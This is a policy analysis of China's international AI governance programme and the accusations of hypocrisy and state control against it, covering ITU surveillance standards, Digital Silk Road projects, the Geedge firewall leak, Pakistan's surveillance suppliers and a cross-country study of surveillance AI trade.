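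The charge of hypocrisy mostly fails on privacy, because China opposes the "illegal" collection of personal data and Chinese law defines what is illegal. Lam writes that Chinese AI rules protect users fairly well in their dealings with companies, through provisions on consent, access and data protection, but do not restrict the state. Police surveillance can therefore be lawful in China and compatible with the GAIGI. This is worse for privacy than a broken promise, because China has made no commitment against such surveillance that others could hold it to.

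Caster and HRIC mainly object to state control. Caster argues that sovereignty, as China applies it, leads to "deference to state control of information". He does not claim that China hides its belief in sovereignty. HRIC fears that other countries will copy a definition of safety that China already uses openly at home. In its statement, HRF comes closer to accusing China of hypocrisy, warning that talk of guardrails must not distract from repression.

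In *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), two researchers at The Future of Free Speech, a centre at Vanderbilt University, write that the Action Plan sounds well-intentioned "on the surface" and that readers should judge it against China's censorship at home. In an earlier comparison of how AI policy in six jurisdictions protects free expression, they ranked the United States first and China last. They also criticize the European Union for vague duties to reduce "negative effects on society", and the Trump administration for pressing its own idea of neutral AI on companies. China's domestic practice is a reasonable guide to what it may mean by a vague word such as "safety", but a clause about weather forecasting or training is still not about censorship.

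Much of Wang's case for the state-control charge rests on omissions. Short diplomatic texts leave out almost everything, so omissions are usually weak evidence. But the omission of human rights looks deliberate, because China has repeatedly left the term out of its own texts but can evidently accept it when another government drafts the text. Two weeks after announcing the GAIGI, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement of a British summit on AI safety, which mentions the protection of human rights.

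Wang also argues that China gives little attention to anyone except governments, which is only partly right. China invites "civil organizations, and individuals" to take part in the GAIGI, and point 13 of the Action Plan calls for a "multi-stakeholder governance model". But the participants named under point 13 are companies, think tanks, researchers and developers, who can advise on technology without questioning how a government uses it. The list includes no clear place for an organization like ARTICLE 19.

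The joint statements are harder to interpret than China's own texts. In July 2025 the BRICS countries called digital sovereignty and the right to development the "key" to global AI governance. Wang treats this as an example of Beijing's language, but Brazil, India and South Africa also endorsed the statement, and a government can want digital sovereignty without wanting censorship.

### The agreements China stayed out of

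As another kind of evidence for hypocrisy, Wang points out that China praises inclusive cooperation but tends to stay out of agreements that others organize. In September 2024 China did not sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. That month it also declined to endorse a blueprint for the military use of AI that dozens of countries backed at a summit in Seoul.

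China's absence from the convention is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it seems. Members of the Council of Europe, a regional organization to which China does not belong, negotiated the treaty, and the European Union, Britain and the United States were among its signatories, according to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*. Most countries in Africa and Asia also stayed out, and no one accused them of hypocrisy. Some Chinese lawyers object to the treaty on legal grounds. Shen Wei and Wu Bingxuan (2025), in *人工智能治理需要什么样的国际条约？*, fault its form, drafting and limited participation, and want China to help write international AI law. Still, any government that wanted to show its commitment to human rights in AI could have said that it intended to join.

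In the GAIGI, China asks countries, especially major ones, to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI, so its refusal in Seoul is a little awkward. But when governments met again in Spain in early 2026, neither China nor the United States joined the declaration. Since both leading AI powers have refused such texts, China's refusal is little evidence about its censorship. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, another counter-example to the claim that it avoids other countries' frameworks.

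### China's case for its programme

China's main defence is that AI is unjustly distributed today. At the July conference, Xi warned of "historical injustice in AI", according to PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*. He meant that countries that missed out on earlier technologies could miss out again. UN officials in Shanghai similarly urged governments to cooperate so that AI's benefits reach developing nations, according to Caixin's *U.N. Officials Urge Multilateral AI Rules to Avert Economic Divide* (2026). In Xinhua's account, Guterres said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI.

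In Global Times' *Beyond competition* (2026), Herve Azoulay, a professor at a French business school, argues that developing countries should help write the rules instead of just consuming the technology, and that China's training places and cooperation centres are a step towards this. Another contributor, Josef Gregory Mahoney of East China Normal University, mentions Kenyan farmers who raise their yields with monitoring systems developed with Chinese teams. The article doesn't include the number of farmers or the size of the gain, so the example is little more than an illustration.

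The programme's appeal does not depend on such examples. Yang's *World Internet Conference and China's Promotion of Cyber Sovereignty*, which analysed a decade of official documents and Chinese media reports, found that China promotes cyber sovereignty in language close to that of the Non-Aligned Movement, the grouping of states that refused to join either side in the Cold War. Non-interference appeals to governments with memories of colonial rule for reasons unrelated to censorship. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, published on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, accepts that poorer countries will welcome help with AI but warns that China's norms will ignore human and political rights. Caster told Noubel that many Asian elites support Chinese digital projects because they want economic development, and that some also want to monitor their own populations.

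This defence is a good answer to the claim that governments joined WAICO mainly to learn repression, but it doesn't answer either accusation against China. The citizens of a country that needs data centres can still need protection from the people who run them, and adding a sentence on free expression to a promise of 5,000 training places would not make the promise less valuable.

Veronika Blablová, writing in the same CEIAS collection as Caster, more directly challenges the charge that China is promoting state control. She thinks it may be a mistake to start by assuming that WAICO exists to set norms, because governance and standards are only one of its pillars. The prospect of getting AI is what attracts members. Washington has helped China by repeatedly changing its rules on foreign access to American models, which makes China look like the steadier supplier. Blablová also thinks WAICO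 could improve safety by encouraging more rigorous testing, since studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones.

She still expects the programme to benefit China politically, by giving it a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN. She also thinks that norms may spread along with infrastructure and models rather than through documents. If she is right, critics who study the wording of the WAICO agreement are missing the evidence that matters, which will be in contracts, software and training courses.

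Caster calls China's bid for leadership in AI governance "more aspirational than impactful" so far, but he thinks dismissing it would be a serious mistake. These views are consistent if the danger lies in habits that form slowly. His assessment also means that ARTICLE 19, which has followed the diplomacy most closely, does not claim that WAICO has yet changed how any government treats its citizens.

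### What ARTICLE 19 wants from the UN

ARTICLE 19 has also proposed a standing agenda item on human rights and gender equality for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the forum for governments and others that the General Assembly created in 2025. The subject would then come up at every session without a government having to raise it. This was the central request of ARTICLE 19's *Informal Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement its adviser Anna Oosterlinck gave at a consultation on 18 March 2026. The statement does not mention China. Oosterlinck also said that nobody should use AI that cannot operate in compliance with human-rights law, which would rule out some systems altogether.

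Her five recommendations are mostly about who takes part:

1. Open up the process by streaming governments' consultations online, accepting written submissions and letting people attend virtually.
2. Create a permanent advisory group of governments, companies, engineers and civil society, modelled on the one that serves the Internet Governance Forum.
3. Use the expertise of the UN human rights office and the UN's independent human-rights experts.
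4. Connect the Dialogue with related UN work, including the Internet Governance Forum and a working group on data governance.
5. Involve companies, to clarify their responsibilities under the UN's principles on business and human rights.

These proposals address the accusation about state control much better than the one about hypocrisy. Critics can demand that a hypocritical government keep its promises, but if a government sincerely puts sovereignty first, they have to get different commitments onto the agenda and bring people who can argue for them into the discussions. ARTICLE 19 does not offer computing power or training, so a minister choosing between its proposals and WAICO's would find that they meet different needs.

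The minister does not have to choose, though, because China also supports the Dialogue. China states this support in point 11 of the Action Plan, where it also calls for a digital order based on international law and respect for national sovereignty. If other governments take up ARTICLE 19's request, China will have to decide whether a forum it has endorsed may discuss human rights at every meeting.

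## Do Chinese standards and exports carry these controls abroad?

Blablová expects norms to spread along with infrastructure and models. If they do, technical specifications, contracts and software should contain traces of them. Two places to look are the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency whose members write telecommunications standards, and the countries that buy Chinese networks and surveillance systems. The evidence from the buyer countries is much stronger than the evidence from the ITU.

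### How a company's draft becomes a UN standard

Companies can join the ITU's standards branch alongside governments, and they write much of its text. A proposal goes through four steps:

1. A member company sends a written proposal to a study group, a standing committee of governments and companies. For example, China Telecom submitted the ITU's *proposed new work item on requirements for face recognition systems* (2017), together with some initial text. Only people with an ITU account can open the document.
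2. If the meeting agrees, the proposal becomes a work item, and members revise the draft until they reach consensus.
3. The finished draft takes one of two approval routes. The fast route allows four weeks for comments, and the text passes if nobody objects. The slow route is for texts with consequences for policy or regulation. It includes a formal consultation of governments, and a single government can block the text at the final meeting.
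4. The ITU publishes the text as a "Recommendation", which binds nobody until a law or a purchase contract requires it.

A ministry buying cameras needs a specification for its tender, and the ITU's is free and carries the UN's name. Developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy, according to the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards*. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights online, told the newspaper that African states tend to go along with the ITU and China because they "don't have the resources to develop standards themselves". The Financial Times also notes that American and European companies dominate other standards bodies, so Chinese companies have ordinary commercial reasons to prefer the ITU.

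Money may add to the pressure to adopt Chinese standards. In Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019), Tom Duesterberg of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, says that China offers equipment and funding on condition that the buyer uses its standards. The article doesn't cite a contract with such a condition. It also says that once a poor country has installed a complex system, changing it is extremely difficult, a claim that needs less proof.

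### Facial recognition and "New IP"

In December 2019 the Financial Times, citing leaked documents, reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and city and vehicle surveillance. LinuxSecurity's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* lists police work, monitoring employees and picking out targets in crowds among the suggested uses.

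Critics objected that the drafts went beyond engineering. Axios compared a technical standard to the specification for an MP3 file, which normally defines how a device encodes a song but not which songs to allow. But the draft on facial recognition required systems to store features such as race and skin colour, according to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*. If race is a searchable field, the police can look for everyone of one ethnic group, and a buyer who copied the standard into a contract would get that ability without asking for it. A draft on smart street lights also closely matched one of ZTE's products.

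Mehwish Ansari of ARTICLE 19 complained that "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts" attended the meetings. According to *Corporations and the making of public standards in international law*, Western governments rallied against the proposals officially to protect privacy, but corporate influence over public standards was also at stake.

At least one of the drafts failed. According to the ITU's record, members moved *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* to the slow approval route in March 2020 and agreed to stop work on it in April 2021. The record gives no reason, so the critics may or may not have influenced the decision. The ITU had already published a related standard, *Requirements for big data-enhanced visual surveillance services*, in 2019, seven months before the Financial Times story. It covers searching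 video, detecting events and predicting what will happen next.

In September 2019, Huawei, two Chinese network operators and China's industry ministry made a more ambitious proposal, called "New IP". They proposed that the ITU work on a successor to the Internet Protocol, the rules computers use to address and send data to each other. Unlike the current protocol, New IP would have guaranteed delivery times, for uses such as remote surgery. It would also have used flexible addresses to connect very different kinds of network, including satellites.

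Opponents argued that engineers could meet these needs by improving existing protocols, and that the work belonged in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which is open to anyone, rather than in a body of governments. They also feared that the design would let network operators link traffic to known users and cut off a particular address. *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, calls New IP an effort to support a "centrally managed internet". Huawei replied that it was solving technical problems and had no such aim. ITU members did not agree to take up the proposal, though related ideas returned later under other names.

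China's role in AI standards in 2025 and 2026 is clearer from its plans than from finished standards. The Action Plan of July 2025 calls for more AI standards through the ITU and other international bodies, and WAICO is supposed to help align its members' standards. China had also signed 85 standardization agreements with 49 countries by 2019, but most of these agreements are not public. There is no sign so far that any international standard includes the political-content tests from China's domestic chatbot standard.

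The ITU has become a little more open to human-rights arguments. Global Partners Digital (2024) reports that a resolution on the metaverse was the first ITU resolution with explicit human-rights language. In November 2025, the ITU (2025) published a survey on how its study groups deal with human rights.

### ARTICLE 19's reports on the Digital Silk Road

ARTICLE 19 has published two studies of the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of China's Belt and Road Initiative. *The Digital Silk Road* (ARTICLE 19, 2024) covers Cambodia, Malaysia, Nepal and Thailand. ARTICLE 19 collected media reports and other open sources on each country, then asked local civil-society experts to check this material and say which projects worried them most. This is a good way to find problems, but projects that nobody complained about get less attention.

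ARTICLE 19 (2025) selected Indonesia, Pakistan and Vietnam for *Cybersecurity with Chinese Characteristics* "to show how PRC authoritarian models are spreading". These cases can illustrate how influence works but not how often it succeeds, because the selection leaves out countries that bought Chinese equipment and kept their internet free.

Cambodia's National Internet Gateway is the most developed example. In February 2021 the government ordered internet providers to send all traffic through gateways under its control. Gateway operators must keep traffic data for a year and block connections that affect national income, security, social order, morality, culture or traditions. These terms are so broad that they could cover almost anything. The government put off the planned start in February 2022, but in 2023 it began building a national data centre that ARTICLE 19 expects the gateway to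 use.

The link to China is partly documented and partly inferred. China has supplied at least 1,000 cameras for Cambodia's capital, as well as a police headquarters whose command centre probably processes the footage. Huawei is Cambodia's only authorized cloud provider. The government has not named a contractor for the gateway, but local experts believe it is Huawei or ZTE. The gateway clearly resembles China's system, though Cambodian officials said they had studied models from several countries. ARTICLE 19 writes that one "can speculate" that they learned from China.

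Cambodia's rulers had their own reasons for wanting the gateway. In February 2023 they closed Voice of Democracy, one of the country's last independent news organizations, after it reported on corruption in the prime minister's family, and they needed no Chinese equipment to do so. ARTICLE 19 accepts that China "may not be the principal driver" of the decline in internet freedom but argues that China supplied the network and the know-how. This more modest claim fits the evidence, since Chinese support made an existing aim cheaper and easier to achieve.

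The other countries in the 2024 report also make it hard to treat Chinese technology as the cause. The report says Thailand's turn from democracy began before the Digital Silk Road; the 2014 military coup came a year before China formally launched the programme. Malaysia is among the ten largest recipients of Belt and Road support but has not become nearly as repressive as Cambodia, and in 2021 it chose Sweden's Ericsson over Huawei and ZTE to build its state-owned 5G network. Nepal is the clearest case of pressure from Beijing. ARTICLE 19 finds that Chinese economic support depends partly on Nepal's willingness to monitor and persecute Tibetan refugees. Meeting that demand doesn't require any particular technology.

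According to the 2025 report, Indonesia has adopted the language of cyber sovereignty and takes part in Chinese technical exchanges, while Vietnam requires real-name registration and strict content moderation. Vietnam's cybersecurity law closely follows China's. In 2018, tens of thousands of people protested against the law and a plan to grant foreign investors long land leases. But Vietnam is also a one-party communist state, so its leaders would probably have wanted such a law even without China's example.

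ARTICLE 19 presents Taiwan as the alternative, mainly because it involves civil society in policymaking and regulates content separately from protecting critical networks. That separation is useful because Chinese-style cybersecurity laws tend to treat a hacked power station and an unwelcome article as the same kind of threat. Taiwan's model is harder to export because many governments avoid official dealings with Taiwan to stay on good terms with China, and adopting its laws doesn't bring financing for a 5G network.

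### What Geedge sold

In 2024 someone leaked more than 100,000 internal documents from Geedge Networks, a Beijing company whose founder, Fang Binxing, led the design of China's national internet filter, the Great Firewall. A group of journalists and human-rights researchers studied the documents for almost a year and published their findings in September 2025. InterSecLab, a research group that took part, found contracts between Geedge and the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one other country it could not identify.

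Geedge's system sits inside internet providers' networks. According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), it can block websites and apps, detect the tools people use to get around censorship, locate individual users and shut down the internet in a region. It can also infect users with malware and flood a website with traffic until it fails. In Myanmar, Geedge helped the military government block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp.

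The Geedge leak is the best evidence that China exports its domestic controls. Geedge tested new features in Xinjiang, including a tool that maps a person's relationships from their contacts, online groups and the websites they visit. Other features raise an alert when a targeted person enters a certain area or changes a SIM card. Foreign clients can later receive features first tested in China through software updates, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Internet censorship tools exported along Belt and Road*. The leak doesn't establish that every client has the Xinjiang tools, and most of what Geedge sold is network filtering, which needn't involve AI.

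The leak is also relevant to the charge of hypocrisy because the GAIGI has a sovereignty clause. InterSecLab found that Geedge's employees in China manage the system remotely, and that the company shared data about its clients' internet users with students at a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A client may have agreed to this, but if not, it conflicts with sovereignty, the principle that China emphasizes most. Geedge is a private company, though, and its work with a state academy doesn't prove that Chinese diplomats arranged its sales.

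As in Cambodia, the buyers had their own plans for such controls. Kazakhstan was probably Geedge's first customer, but its plans predate the company, which did not exist until 2018. The Diplomat (2025) reports that in December 2015 the state-backed provider announced that every user would have to install a "national security certificate", which would have let the authorities read encrypted traffic. All four of the identified governments signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026, but their dealings with Geedge began years earlier, so WAICO cannot have caused them.

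### Pakistan's many suppliers

Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) describes the Web Monitoring System, a firewall that can block websites and virtual private networks or cut internet access. It also describes the Lawful Intercept Management System, which gives the armed forces and the main intelligence agency access to calls, text messages, locations and browsing. Amnesty calculates that this system lets the government spy on more than four million people at a time. Its operators can see which sites a person visits, but they can't read pages on encrypted ones.

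Amnesty traced the suppliers through commercial trade databases and the Geedge leak. The companies' answers below come from Amnesty, Global Voices and The Express Tribune (2025).

| Company | Country | What it supplied | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandvine, now AppLogic Networks | Canada | Technology for the first firewall, from 2018 | It has grievance procedures to prevent misuse |
| Geedge Networks | China | Technology for the new firewall, from 2023 | None to Amnesty |
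| Niagara Networks | United States | Equipment for tapping and combining traffic in the new firewall | It follows US export rules and doesn't know who the end users are |
| Thales | France | Software that enforces Geedge's licences | Geedge's product works without it and Thales has no part in the surveillance |
| Utimaco | Germany | The interception system | It answered early questions but not the findings |
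| Datafusion | United Arab Emirates | Monitoring centres where officers view intercepted data | It sells only to law enforcement and doesn't make the interception system |

Geedge and Utimaco supplied central parts of the two systems, while Thales's software only controls how long a customer may use a product. Pakistan could intercept its citizens' calls with German and Emirati technology and had a Canadian firewall before it had a Chinese one, so a report on the Chinese company alone would have left out most of this history.

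### Censorship inside open-weight models

Chinese AI models can spread political restrictions without any government contract. An open-weight model that a foreign developer downloads keeps any refusals the Chinese company trained into it, though not the filters in the company's app. More training can remove those refusals. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects that China censors.

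Few developers have a reason to go to that trouble. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, adapted Alibaba's Qwen models to create Sunflower, a model for Ugandan languages. Training a model in those languages does not necessarily change how it answers questions about Tiananmen Square, so some of Qwen's restrictions could survive in Sunflower. Testers could check by asking both models the same political questions in English and Luganda. Inherited refusals would limit what Ugandans can learn about China, but unlike a firewall, they would not help the Ugandan government silence its own critics.

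### Do exports change governments, or do repressive governments buy?

Case studies can't settle this, because they rarely include countries where nothing happened. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) compares many countries instead. It uses company websites, news reports and an earlier index of AI surveillance to identify 1,636 cross-border deals for facial-recognition technology between 2008 and 2021, with 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China had the most deals, with 250, and the United States had 215.

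To see whether China sells disproportionately to undemocratic governments, they estimated an equation of this form for the 100 largest economies:

trade = β₀ + β₁(autocracy) + β₂(AI) + β₃(autocracy × AI) + controls

Here "trade" is 1 if a country buys a given technology from China and 0 if it doesn't, and "autocracy" includes weak democracies. The comparison group is other advanced technologies, such as robotics. β₃ therefore measures how much more likely these governments are to buy Chinese surveillance AI, beyond their general tendency to buy advanced Chinese products. The estimate is 0.22, or about 22 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.10, and it is close to zero for American exports. Chinese aid does not explain the difference. Even so, mature democracies account for almost half of China's deals.

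The timing of purchases suggests that demand comes first. In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation increase in political unrest is associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of buying Chinese surveillance AI in the same year. Purchases do not rise before the unrest. The estimate is only borderline significant, and the measure of unrest is broad, counting expressions of disapproval as well as riots. But the pattern is consistent with governments seeking surveillance tools in response to protests.

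There is much less evidence that the technology then changes the government. Countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also saw a greater decline in the quality of their elections, but Beraja and colleagues caution that the purchases and the decline may be "joint outcomes" of a government's move towards more control. The decline associated with American imports is about as large, though less certain, which supports their caution. Among countries that bought more than the median amount of Chinese AI during unrest, 1 of 21 later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 others. This is weak evidence of an effect, because there are few cases and the heavy buyers may already have been more repressive.

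The study gives much stronger support to the view that repressive governments seek out Chinese surveillance technology than to the view that the technology makes governments repressive. The exports can still do harm, since a better tool can help a government that is already repressive stay in power. The study's data end in 2021 and come from public announcements, so they would miss secret contracts like many of Geedge's.

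### The charge of double standards

China's defenders can point out that Western companies sell surveillance technology to the same governments, and the organizations largely agree. Amnesty blames China, the United Arab Emirates, and countries in Europe and North America for failing to regulate these exports. ARTICLE 19 wants democracies and technology companies to stop selling infrastructure or dual-use technology to any government where the risk of censorship or surveillance is high. It adds that criticizing China's model is not enough and that governments must also refrain from passing similar laws. Both ARTICLE 19 reports are about Chinese cooperation, so they cannot show whether Western suppliers do more or less harm in the same countries.

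Western companies can reply that if they don't sell these tools, China will. ARTICLE 19 calls this argument counterproductive and says companies use it to excuse their dealings with abusive governments. But something like what these companies describe did happen in Pakistan, where the censorship continued after Sandvine left in 2023. Geedge took over and, according to Global Voices, built on the hardware Sandvine had left behind.

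Geedge's firewall in Pakistan used equipment from an American supplier that says it doesn't know where its products end up. An export control requiring the supplier to find out could have made the firewall slower or more expensive to build, though Geedge could still have looked for a replacement.
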